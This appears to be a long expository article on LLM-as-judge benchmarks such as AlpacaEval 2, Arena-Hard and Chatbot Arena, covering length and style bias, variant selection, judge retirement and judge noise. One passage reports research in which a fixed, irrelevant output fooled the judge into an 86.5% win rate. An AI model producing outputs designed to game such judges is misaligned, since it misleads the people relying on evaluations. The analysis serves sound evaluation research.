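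Hu and colleagues asked 25 people who worked in the tech industry to judge the same answers that GPT-4 Turbo judged, with five people rating each batch. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the answers, using one of three prompts. One asked for brevity, one asked for detail, and a "quality" prompt asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers. The "matched" columns come from a different method, described below.

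| Prompt | Judge, raw | Judge, corrected | People, raw | Judge, matched | People, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 16.0% | 35.2% | 10.8% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 54.1% | 61.6% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Quality | 70.2% | 49.4% | 66.7% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

The judge's raw win rates are within about 5 points of those from human raters, while the corrected ones differ by 7 to 24 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that the correction is unreliable. But the human votes include what people thought of the extra detail in longer answers, and the correction is meant to remove that effect. A developer who wants to know which answers users will prefer should look at the raw win rate, ideally with human ratings. The corrected rate is more relevant to a claim that a new method improved the answers in some way other than making them longer.

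### Matching the lengths instead

Hu and colleagues' alternative, AdapAlpaca, changes the reference answer instead of fitting a regression. It uses the five sets of GPT-4 Turbo answers described above, one for each range of lengths. If a new model's answer has 450 words, the judge compares it with the reference answer from the set for 400 to 600 words.

This gives a fairer test of the regression, because both methods are meant to compare answers of equal length. For the concise answers in the table, the regression's estimate is 35.2%, compared with 29.6% from people in matched comparisons. For the "quality" answers, its estimate is 9.5 points too low. Hu and colleagues ran the same three prompts on Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. The regression seems to have overcorrected, since across all three models its estimates were too high for every set of concise answers, by 6 to 22 points, and too low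 for every set of longer ones, by 1 to 10 points.

The two methods measure slightly different things, however. The regression estimates how the new model would have done if its answer had been as long as the reference's, while matching compares the new model's actual answer with a reference answer of the same length. The results could differ, because a model that is good at short answers might not be good at long ones.

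Matching answers by length also has weaknesses. The ranges are 200 words wide, so a 390-word answer can be compared with a 210-word one. The reference model had to write to a word count, which may have made some of its answers worse. And if a question needs only one sentence, a model that writes 500 words is compared with a reference answer of similar length, so it isn't penalized for the unnecessary words.

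*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* avoids some of these problems by putting a word limit in the prompt. An answer over the limit automatically loses, and the judge compares the rest as usual. This makes length part of the task, so nobody has to guess how long an answer should be. It also tests whether a model can keep to a word limit, which models of the time often failed to do. The April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit on 49.3% of instructions.

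### How much of a training gain is length?

Hu and colleagues applied length matching to Tülu 2, a family of open models available both before and after DPO. The training made the answers about 40% longer at all three model sizes. These are the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo:

| Model size | Raw: before → after DPO | Gain | Matched: before → after DPO | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 3.60% → 8.33% | 4.73 | 5.84% → 9.04% | 3.20 |
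| 13B | 4.35% → 10.82% | 6.47 | 8.07% → 13.17% | 5.10 |
| 70B | 7.34% → 15.67% | 8.33 | 10.94% → 17.90% | 6.96 |

DPO still improved the models when the reference answers were of similar length, so longer answers didn't account for all of the gain. Between 68% and 84% of the raw percentage-point gain remained.

That may be too generous, because the matched win rates start from a higher level, where each added point raises the odds of winning by a smaller proportion. Going from 3% to 6% slightly more than doubles the odds, while going from 10% to 13% raises them by about a third. On the Bradley-Terry scale, which uses the logarithm of the odds, the 7B model's gain falls from 0.89 to 0.47. By this measure, only 53% to 67% of the gains remain.

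The raw and matched gains differ by about 1.5 points at each size. With 805 instructions, the standard error of a single win rate near 8% can be up to about 1 point, so a result at one size would be weak evidence, but the agreement across all three sizes makes it more convincing. Matching may also understate the benefit of DPO, because a model that learns to write longer answers is compared with longer reference answers and gets less credit for any extra text that is useful.

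When two training methods produce answers of different lengths, the correction can change which one looks better. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* compares ordinary DPO with a version that also teaches the model to obey word limits. On Llama 3 8B, ordinary DPO led on raw win rate, 7.8% to 7.2%, but trailed after the correction, 13.9% to 15.7%. On the chat version of Llama 2 70B, ordinary DPO was nearly equal on raw win rate, 12.6% to 12.9%, and led after the correction, 23.3% to 20.5%.

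*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) had a similar problem when comparing two ways of choosing the better answer in each training pair. One used GPT-4o's verdicts, and the other assumed that the larger model's answer was better. The model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts did poorly on AlpacaEval 2, and the paper suggests this was probably due to the length correction, since that model's answers were about 200 characters longer. Readers therefore need the raw win rate, the corrected win rate and the average answer length to interpret such a comparison. If two models write equally long answers and one has both the higher raw and the higher corrected win rate, length is unlikely to explain the difference.

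### Other judges and other features of style

Length bias varies between judges. Norman and colleagues found hardly any on MT-Bench. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other. Gemini Pro, Gemini Flash and Llama preferred the longer answer, GPT-4o was nearly neutral, and Claude leaned towards the shorter one. When the shorter answer was incomplete, all five chose the complete one at least 88% of the time.

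Stronger judges also seem less affected by padding. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), adding a fixed, harmless passage had an effect of 0.547 on a small Qwen3 judge and about 0.13 on the MiniMax judges, on the scale used in that paper. AlpacaEval's regression can adapt to a new judge because it estimates φ from that judge's verdicts. A judge that favored short answers would produce a negative φ.

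However, the regression only corrects for length. When only one of two answers contained a list, the original GPT-4 judge preferred the one with the list 69% of the time, while crowd workers preferred it 61% of the time. Li and colleagues also found that judges gave more weight to style than to content, including factual accuracy. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding terms to the regression for features such as lists, but each one would require deciding, as with length, whether the feature is useful or just decoration. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that correcting a single bias during training can push a model towards exploiting others. For instance, a new method might keep its answers short and still raise its win rate by adding headings and bullet points.

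*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that a program that returned the same text to every instruction reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. The text had nothing to do with the instructions, so a high corrected win rate can't prove by itself that a model gives good answers. The 0.98 correlation with Chatbot Arena comes from 38 ordinary chatbots, so it doesn't show that the test works on text designed to fool the judge.

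This result is not evidence that ordinary submissions cheat. Normal post-training is very unlikely to produce a single text that beats GPT-4 Turbo on every instruction, and anyone who read a few of the answers would notice. Subtler habits that the judge rewards are harder to spot. To find out whether they explain a 3-point gain, researchers would need other evidence, such as human ratings or scores on tasks that a program can check.

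## Arena-Hard: do higher win rates go with better performance elsewhere?

An 8-billion-parameter model scored higher than a version of GPT-4 on Arena-Hard, a win-rate test made up of difficult prompts. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum et al., 2024) reports 40.8% for Llama 3 8B after supervised fine-tuning on the public Magpie dataset, followed by DPO. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang et al., 2024), which introduced the test, reports 37.9% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4.

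DPO alone raised the 8-billion-parameter model's Arena-Hard score from 18.0% to 40.8%. GPT-4's 95% interval runs from 35.1% to 40.3%, so the two models may be about equal. Even a tie would be surprising, since GPT-4 was far ahead of models that size on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Feuer and colleagues asked whether gains like this go with gains on tests that have known answers.

### How Arena-Hard works

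Li and colleagues started with 200,000 prompts that visitors typed into Chatbot Arena. They removed duplicates, non-English prompts and longer conversations, then sorted the rest into about 4,000 topics. GPT-4 Turbo checked each prompt for seven qualities, such as complexity and the need for specialist knowledge. "Yo, what up my brother" had none of them, while a request for a program that counts the faces in each frame of a video had all seven. The team kept prompts with at least six qualities, dropped topics that averaged below five, and took two prompts from each of 250 topics.

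For each of the 500 prompts, GPT-4 Turbo compares the new model's answer with one from the reference model, the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The judge first writes its own answer, then picks one of five verdicts, which range from "significantly better" for one model to "significantly better" for the other, with a tie in the middle. It judges each pair of answers in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley-Terry fit turns these into a win rate, with clear losses counting more than narrow ones.

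Arena-Hard separates models well. Among 20 leading models of early 2024, 87.4% of pairs had 95% confidence intervals that didn't overlap, compared with 22.6% on MT-Bench. But a judge that strongly and consistently favored a certain style could also separate models well.

### Do the benchmarks agree?

Feuer and colleagues compared the results of eight top models on four benchmarks. LiveBench and HELM score answers against known solutions. Chatbot Arena uses human votes, and Arena-Hard uses an LLM judge.

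| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| LiveBench and HELM | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The two scored benchmarks agree closely with each other, and so do the two based on preferences. Agreement between the two kinds is weaker.

Eight models are too few to estimate a correlation precisely. The usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about −0.42 to 0.86 around 0.40, so the true correlation could be strong or slightly negative. The gap between 0.94 and 0.40 is better supported, because both figures use the same eight HELM scores. A test that allows for this overlap gives a p-value of about 0.02, although the comparison picks out the two most extreme of the six correlations.

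The choice of top models also matters, because correlations tend to shrink when models are similar and small differences and noise make up more of the variation. All four benchmarks would probably agree much better across a wider range, such as from the models of 2023 to today's. But the narrow range can't be the whole explanation, since LiveBench and HELM agreed closely on the same eight models.

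### What the judge rewards

To find out what the judge was responding to, Feuer and colleagues rewrote its instructions. The judge now had to compare the two answers on five criteria before giving an overall verdict. Four judges took part: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The table shows how closely models' scores on each criterion tracked their overall scores, averaged over the judges:

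| Criterion | Correlation with the overall score |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges give style far more weight than the instructions call for. The correlations alone don't establish this. The models ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to versions of GPT, and over such a range almost any measure of quality will track the overall score. A judge that rates an answer highly overall may also rate it highly on every criterion. In 12,000 of GPT-4o's judgments, the ratings for style, completeness and correctness depended about equally on a single underlying factor, so it is hard to tell which of the three determined the verdict.

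An experiment with altered answers gets around this problem by changing one thing at a time. Feuer and colleagues took the answers of the 8-billion-parameter model and altered them in four ways, then had GPT-4o-mini judge them again. Losses are percentages of the original score:

| Version | What changed | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bland | GPT-4o-mini rewrote the answer with as few different words as possible | 8% |
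| Wrong | The researchers changed one important fact | 13% |
| Concise | GPT-4o-mini cut the answer as short as it could | 63% |
| Sarcastic | GPT-4o-mini made the tone rude and jeering throughout | 96% |

A model that started at 40% would fall to 34.8% with the wrong facts and to 1.6% with the sarcasm.

These changes differ greatly in size. In a published example, a long plan for a chatbot that answers questions about files has one false sentence, which advises against formatting the data consistently. The sarcastic version mocks the user in nearly every line. A fairer comparison would limit the sarcasm to one sentence or make most of the facts wrong. The judge's instructions also specified a "conversational and friendly" tone, which meant penalizing rudeness.

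The 13% loss is still worrying, because each answer contained an important error and the judge mostly failed to detect it or gave it little weight. The 63% loss for concise answers is also hard to justify, because the judge's instructions were not to favour longer answers. Some of that loss may be fair, since the rewriting removed tips and code comments that a user might want.

Answers that looked more impressive didn't always score higher. When Feuer and colleagues added real references to another model's answers, that model's score fell by about half, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary.

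### SOS-Bench

Feuer and colleagues also built a benchmark with known answers, SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style"). It has 152,380 items from 19 existing benchmarks, grouped into world knowledge, instruction following and safety. They treat one model as better aligned than another only if it does better in all three groups.

The groups differ greatly in size, with about 129,000 items in safety and only 740 in instruction following. If every item counts equally, MMLU-Pro and BBH make up 83% of the world-knowledge score, so that score reflects reasoning as well as knowledge.

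Feuer and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on three datasets, then applied DPO with the same preference data each time. The arrows show scores before and after DPO:

| Fine-tuning data | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 25.5 → 24.5 | 43.8 → 44.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 4.3 → 12.4 |
| Magpie | 23.6 → 21.8 | 36.6 → 38.5 | 43.9 → 48.9 | 18.0 → 40.8 |
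| UltraChat | 23.2 → 21.4 | 41.4 → 39.4 | 47.9 → 48.5 | 9.2 → 13.8 |

DPO raised the Arena-Hard score and lowered the world knowledge score every time, the latter by 1 to 1.8 points. Each knowledge score has an interval of about half a point around it, so these losses are probably too large to be explained by chance in the choice of items. The changes in instruction following are well within the noise. Safety rose by 5 points for the Magpie model and hardly changed for the others.

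The mismatch was clearest before DPO. The Tulu model did better than the Magpie model in all three groups of scored tests, by 1.9, 7.2 and 6.7 points, but its Arena-Hard score was less than a quarter as high. Choosing between the two datasets by win rate would therefore have favored Magpie.

Results for a single training run can vary. In a second comparison, of five preference methods, the UltraChat model started at 4.36 on Arena-Hard instead of 9.2, and DPO lowered its safety score by 1.1 points instead of raising it by 0.6. The general pattern was the same. All five methods at least doubled the Arena-Hard score, to between 10.6 and 15.7, while the world knowledge score changed by −1.9 to +0.4 points.

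The win-rate gains still have some value. A clearer explanation or a better-organized plan can be more useful to the person who asked for it, and a multiple-choice test can't detect the difference. But DPO raised the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate by 23 points while lowering its performance on the knowledge and reasoning questions in SOS-Bench, so the win rate can't be used to measure those abilities.

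### Controlling for style

Li and colleagues dealt with style bias by extending AlpacaEval's idea of correcting for length. They added four features to the Bradley-Terry model: length and the density of headings, bold text and lists. With these, the log-odds that answer A beats answer B become

(strength of A − strength of B) + Σ γ × (style difference)

where each γ measures how much the judge's verdicts depend on one feature. For length, the style difference before rescaling is

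(length of A − length of B) / (length of A + length of B)

A 20-token gap then counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens. AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two gaps alike. The style-controlled score uses only the strengths, not the γ terms.

To test the method, Li and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B different instructions about how to write. "Markdown" here means symbols that produce headings, bold text and lists.

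| Instruction | Average length in tokens | Raw score | Style-controlled score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 606 | 44.5 | 41.7 |
| As much detail as possible | 834 | 53.5 | 39.8 |
| As much markdown as possible | 601 | 44.9 | 34.9 |
| No markdown | 522 | 37.5 | 39.9 |

Asking for detail raised the raw score by 9 points and lowered the controlled score by 2. Results for Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-3.5 Turbo were similar, and no instruction raised any model's controlled score. However, heavy markdown lowered Llama's controlled score by nearly 7 points, so the control isn't neutral and might undervalue a model that uses formatting well.

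Li and colleagues then compared the results with human votes from Chatbot Arena, corrected for style in the same way. They report agreement of 98.6% for Arena-Hard with style control, 94.4% for Arena-Hard without style control, 83.8% for length-controlled AlpacaEval and 30.3% for MT-Bench.

The paper defines agreement as an average over all pairs of models, where a pair scores 1 if both rankings confidently put the same model ahead, −1 if they confidently disagree, and 0 if either can't separate the models. Arena-Hard separated only 86.8% of the pairs, so agreement under this definition could not be higher than 86.8%, yet the reported figure is 98.6%. All four published figures fit a calculation over 142 of the 190 pairs, presumably those that the human votes separated. If so, the 98.6% leaves out the 48 pairs that the votes did not separate, and a new model and its control model would often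 be such a pair.

The rank correlation covers all 20 models and is also 98.6%. At that level, a model's two ranks typically differ by about one place.

This is good evidence that Arena-Hard predicts which models people prefer, but it doesn't resolve the disagreement with Feuer and colleagues. Style control removes the effect of length and formatting, but people can still vote for an answer because its tone is friendly or confident. They may also overlook the same factual errors as the judge, so agreement with human preferences doesn't show that the judge catches those errors.

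### How good is the human standard?

A visitor to Chatbot Arena types a prompt, reads two answers from unnamed models, and votes for one of them or a tie. Nobody tells voters which criteria to use or checks whether they chose a correct answer. Feuer and colleagues found that human votes also correlated only moderately with the scored benchmarks, at 0.65 and 0.68, which suggests that the lack of criteria and checking matters.

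The votes also depend on who visits. *The Leaderboard Illusion* points out that the site attracts many developers. A public sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about Star Trek and none about Chaucer. The mix of prompts also changes over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

Human voters have some of the same biases as model judges. In March 2026, Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons. Voters in these comparisons favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the operators added terms to the Bradley-Terry fit to correct for both biases.

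### Picking the best of several variants

*The Leaderboard Illusion* mainly criticizes Chatbot Arena for letting companies test several unreleased variants of a model under code names and publish only the result for the one they chose. The paper counted 27 such variants from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

Luck makes the highest of several scores too high even if the variants are equally good, as with Epoch AI's use of each model's best score. If each score has a standard error of s, the average gain is 0.56s with two variants, 1.54s with ten and about 2.0s with 27. The researchers tested this by submitting the same model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them. The intervals around these scores were about 21 points each way, which implies a standard error of about 11. Picking the best of 27 equal variants would add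 about 22 points, enough on the Elo scale to raise the expected win rate from 50% to 53%.

Arena, as the site's operators now call themselves, replied that the intervals for the two copies overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but such noise is why picking the higher score gives an advantage. Arena put the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said that it shrinks towards zero as new votes arrive. The paper's simulation gives much larger but inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten variants in one place and about 50 points for 20 variants in another. As Arena pointed out, the simulation's result also depends on how much the researchers assumed the variants differed.

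The more new votes a model receives, the less of its initial lucky advantage remains. If a model has 3,000 votes from before its release and gains 3,000 more, half of that advantage remains if all 6,000 votes count.

Companies can also test variants that really differ. The researchers submitted two versions of a 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 1097 and 1059. If some of that gap is real, new votes will not remove it. Arena considers testing variants a benefit, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. But the variant voters like most may not be the best one at other tasks.

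Both sides had an interest in the dispute. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and Arena was defending its own product. Arena said that any developer could test unreleased models and that its policy had been public since March 2024.

### Llama 4 and the current rules

In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick appeared on the leaderboard in an experimental version that differed from the one Meta released for download. The votes for it were real, but they were evidence about a model that the public could not download. The leaderboard's operators said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). They published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's comparisons and added the downloadable version to the site.

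The operators then changed the rules. Under LMArena's earlier *Leaderboard Policy*, a score stayed provisional until the model had 2,000 new votes, but only if the developer had tested more than ten variants at once. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, dated 30 April 2026, extends this rule to every model tested anonymously before release but sets no fixed number of votes. A developer that wants a score before the official release must confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. Arena removes the model if they turn out to differ.

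Developers may still test several variants, withdraw them and see the results privately. A newer copy of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, also allows this. The rules now deal with lucky scores and swapped models, but developers can still choose the variant that appeals most to voters.

Arena has also started to rely less on votes. Its Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models partly by what users do, such as downloading a file or asking for another attempt.

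### Training experiments with both kinds of score

Data from Chatbot Arena can raise a model's Arena-Hard score directly. In another experiment in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model three times, changing only how much of the data came from the site. GPT-4o compared the results with Llama 3.1 8B's answers:

| Share of data from Chatbot Arena | Arena-Hard win rate | MMLU |
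|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while MMLU fell slightly. Arena objected that the experiment used a judge and no human votes, so it can't show how much a model would gain on Chatbot Arena itself. That objection doesn't affect the Arena-Hard result. The increase in win rate may come partly from a real improvement in answering the kind of prompt that visitors to the site write, and partly from familiarity with the prompts, since 7.3% of those from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

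Najafi and Fyshe (2025), in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation*, report both kinds of score for a new preference method, MMPO, and for DPO. They measured accuracy as the average over ten tests, including MMLU and ARC. For the win rate, they compared each model with its own starting point on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length and averaged over two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. They trained for five epochs at several settings and saved a version of the model, called a checkpoint, after each epoch. The table shows the checkpoints with the highest accuracy and with the highest win rate:

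| Model and method | Best accuracy: accuracy / win rate | Best win rate: accuracy / win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 360M, MMPO | 36.58 / 66.47 | 36.53 / 67.50 |
| 360M, DPO | 36.62 / 57.06 | 35.00 / 71.80 |
| 1B, MMPO | 46.69 / 64.03 | 43.93 / 67.32 |
| 1B, DPO | 47.67 / 46.57 | 43.74 / 51.45 |
| 8B, MMPO | 56.36 / 57.11 | 54.77 / 63.37 |
| 8B, DPO | 59.19 / 64.01 | 57.40 / 64.53 |

Accuracy and Arena-Hard win rate sometimes rank methods the same way. On the 8B model, DPO is ahead on both, whichever way the checkpoint is chosen. On the 1B model, however, the most accurate DPO checkpoint is about 1 point more accurate than the most accurate MMPO checkpoint, but its win rate is more than 17 points lower.

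Picking a checkpoint by its win rate can at best match the highest accuracy, and how far it falls short varies a lot. For MMPO on the 360M model, the shortfall was 0.05 points. For DPO on the 8B model, the checkpoint with the highest win rate beat the most accurate one by half a point of win rate but was 1.79 points less accurate. That is nearly twice the 0.97-point gain that GAW-PO reported over DPO.

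The accuracy and win rate therefore need to come from the same checkpoint. For DPO on the 1B model, the best accuracy (47.67%) and the best win rate (51.45%) came from different checkpoints.

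## The retirement of GPT-4: what happens to win rates when the judge changes

On 26 March 2026, OpenAI shut down two models that many published win rates depend on. One was gpt-4-1106-preview, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo, which is both the judge and the reference model in AlpacaEval 2. The other was gpt-4-0314, the March 2023 version of GPT-4, which is the reference model in Arena-Hard.

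OpenAI's *Deprecations* gives 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for a larger batch of models, including the June 2023 version of GPT-4, the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo and the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. It also lists gpt-4-1106-preview for a second time in this batch. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, a user pointed out that this model had already been shut down in March, and later listed the October date only for its fine-tuned versions.

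Replacement judges may not last long either. OpenAI recommended GPT-5 or GPT-4.1 in place of the two models it shut down in March, and the original GPT-5 is due to shut down on 11 December 2026. Researchers can avoid this problem by using a judge with public weights and keeping a copy.

### What still works without the old judge

A win rate is calculated from the new model's answers, the reference model's answers and the judge's verdicts. The possible uses of an old result depend on which of these were saved.

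If the judge's verdicts were saved, readers can recompute the win rate, count ties differently, refit the length correction or add a confidence interval without the judge. If only the models' answers were saved, a new judge can compare them again, but that is a new measurement and may give a different result. Losing a reference model matters less, because a test can keep using that model's stored answers, as AlpacaEval does.

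Without the old judge, researchers can't score a new model on the old scale. Suppose a 2024 paper reports that GPT-4 Turbo gave the control model a win rate of 18%, and a newer judge now gives a new model 24%. The 6-point gap could come from the training method or from the judge. If the control model's answers survive, the newer judge can score them too, and a win rate of 25% would put the new model a point behind. If the answers are lost but the control model's weights are public, researchers can generate new answers, though this adds some randomness.

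Changing the judge may also require changing the scoring rule. AlpacaEval 2 uses the judge's probabilities, so a 55% preference counts as 0.55 of a win. If the new judge's API returns only text, the same preference counts as a full win.

### One name for several tests

Researchers were already using other models under the name AlpacaEval 2 before the shutdown. *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) replaced both the judge and the reference model. Najafi and Fyshe, whose accuracy and win-rate results appeared in the previous section, also replaced both, but in a different way.

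| Version of AlpacaEval 2 | Judge | Reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-4o-latest | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
| Najafi and Fyshe | GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 | The model before preference training |

Readers can't tell from the name "GPT-4o-latest" which version of GPT-4o did the judging. In *InSPO*, Li, Lan and Qi (2025) describe AlpacaEval 2 as 805 instructions with raw and length-controlled win rates, without naming the judge or the reference model.

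Both papers report a length-controlled win rate for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with DPO, 25.2% in one and 40.3% in the other. The papers started from different versions of Llama, so we can't tell how much of the 15-point gap came from the judge or the reference model. But the gap shows why a reader can't compare a new model's score from one paper with the control model's score from another.

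MT-Bench scores also depend on the judge. *InSPO* reports scores from two judges for every model. GPT-4 gave the two starting models 7.5 and 8.1 out of 10, while GPT-4o gave them 6.2 and 6.9. The paper's new method never added more than 0.2 points. If the method's scores had come from GPT-4o and the control scores from GPT-4, a small improvement would have looked like a large decline.

Scoring both models with the same judge corrects for a judge that is stricter with everyone, but judges can also disagree about which model is better. When a Mistral model was trained separately with two preference methods, SimPO and IPO, GPT-4o scored the SimPO version higher, 6.6 to 6.4, while GPT-4 scored the IPO version higher, 7.8 to 7.6. With only 80 two-part questions, gaps this small could be due to chance.

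### Are newer judges better?

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* tested two ways of upgrading a judge, using a larger model (Qwen3, from 1.7 billion up to 32 billion parameters) and using a newer release (from MiniMax-M2 to M2.7). Each judge chose between paired answers from three datasets, and the researchers checked its choices against existing labels.

The researchers ran 18 tests, each of a single upgrade step. After correction for multiple testing, only two improvements were significant. Both came from the step from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, which raised accuracy on LLMBar, a set of deliberately tricky pairs, from 46.3% to 61.7%. On PandaLM, a broader dataset, the largest Qwen3 model was slightly less accurate (76.9%) than the smallest (77.9%). No judge was best on every dataset.

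None of the MiniMax upgrades made a significant difference, but that doesn't prove the newer releases were no better. LLMBar has 419 pairs, so the measured accuracy of a judge that gets 80% right has a standard error of about 2 points, and the largest difference between successive releases was 2.2 points. Over longer periods, judges have clearly improved, as the JudgeBench results from 2024 and 2026 show.

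Better judges also had less position bias. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of the smallest Qwen3 judge's verdicts on LLMBar, compared with 14.7% for MiniMax-M2.7. Researchers who replace GPT-4 with a newer judge therefore still need to test each pair of answers in both orders.

### Why a jury adds little

Some evaluators ask for several verdicts and take the majority. If a judge is right with probability p and its errors are independent, a majority of three is right with probability

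p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If a judge is right 70% of the time and its votes are independent, the majority of three votes is right 78.4% of the time, and the majority of five is right 83.7% of the time. But a judge that misinterprets a question will probably misinterpret it again. Suppose that out of 100 comparisons, a judge always gets 65 right, always gets 25 wrong and guesses on the other 10. It is right 70% of the time on average. The majority of any odd number of its votes is also right 70% of the time, because repeating the vote doesn't change the result on the first 90 comparisons, and the majority is still right only half the time on the other 10.

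The correlation between errors, ρ, measures this dependence. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if every vote on a comparison is the same. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* uses a formula in which the judge's chance of being right varies from one comparison to the next, and a higher ρ means more variation. For a judge that is right 70% of the time, the formula gives these results:

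| Votes | Independent errors (ρ = 0) | Correlated errors (ρ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 3 | 78.4% | 70.4% |
| 5 | 83.7% | 70.6% |

A ρ of 0.7 is realistic. When the same judge was sampled repeatedly on LLMBar, ρ was between 0.66 and 0.71 for the MiniMax judges and between 0.94 and 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges. Predictions of jury accuracy were typically off by 7.8 points when they assumed independence and by 0.8 points when they used the measured ρ.

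Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their judgments were independent. They can still help if judges favour answers from their own model family, because using several families keeps one family's bias from deciding the result.

The researchers also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts for up to three rounds. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 together reached 89.7% on LLMBar, 24.3 points above their first-round result. But GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%, so the debate did not improve on the stronger judge. The size of the gain is also uncertain because the program replaced unreadable first-round verdicts with "A" and did not record how often.

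### Ten identical reruns

Even the same judge can change its verdicts between runs. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, saved the answers of ten models and had four judges score them ten times, keeping the judges' versions and the prompts fixed and the temperature at zero.

At temperature zero, a model always picks the most probable next token, so identical prompts should give identical verdicts. One likely reason they don't is that servers process many requests together. The number of requests can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which slightly changes the rounding. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and the text after it may then differ. Ayyagari could not inspect the servers to test this.

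The flip rate is the chance that two runs give different verdicts on the same comparison:

| Judge | Flip rate on Arena-Hard | Flip rate on AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (main judge) | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |

On Arena-Hard, Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs for 87.5% of comparisons. On the other 12.5%, pairs of runs disagreed about 40% of the time. Haiku's low flip rate might be partly due to cached replies, since the experiment didn't turn caching off. Gemini ran with the smallest reasoning budget available, so its flip rate might differ at normal settings.

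The overall results were much steadier than the individual verdicts. With Gemini as judge, each model stayed on the same side of 50% against the reference model in all ten runs, and the same models made up the top one, top three and top five. However, Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 3.3 70B, with win rates of 39.6% and 39.3% on AlpacaEval 2, switched order in four of the ten runs.

Sonnet 4.5 was less stable. Its top three on Arena-Hard differed in at least half of all pairs of runs. Haiku's top five also changed often, despite its tiny flip rate, because the fifth- and sixth-place models were nearly tied.

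### Judge noise and too few prompts

A short calculation shows why a 5% flip rate barely affects a win rate. If the judge prefers the new model on a given prompt with probability p, two runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), and the variance of a single verdict is p(1 − p). The variance from judge noise is therefore half the flip rate. Ignoring ties, judge noise gives a win rate over n prompts a standard deviation of

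√(flip rate / 2n)

With Gemini's flip rate and the 500 prompts in Arena-Hard, the standard error from judge noise is √(0.0494/1000), or about 0.7 points. The total standard error of a win rate near 50% is about 2.2 points. A judge whose verdicts never flipped would reduce it only to about 2.1, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts.

Running the judge five times on 500 prompts takes as many judgments as running it once on 2,500 prompts. The reruns would leave the standard error at about 2.1 points, while the extra prompts would reduce it to 1.0. Reruns are easier because they don't require writing new prompts and generating answers to them, but they address the smaller source of error.

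Ayyagari separated the two sources with a bootstrap. A program repeatedly drew random sets of prompts, took one of the ten verdicts for each prompt and checked whether the higher-ranked of two neighbouring models stayed ahead. If it did so in less than 95% of draws, the pair counted as unresolved. Ten models make nine neighbouring pairs:

| Source of variation | Unresolved on Arena-Hard | Unresolved on AlpacaEval 2 |
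|---|---|---|
| Judge only | 3 of 9 | 2 of 9 |
| Prompts only | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| Both | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

These figures are for Gemini. Across the seven completed combinations of judge and test, adding judge noise to prompt noise increased the number of unresolved pairs in only one, by one pair. The counts depend on how close the ten models were to each other.

### Changing the judge

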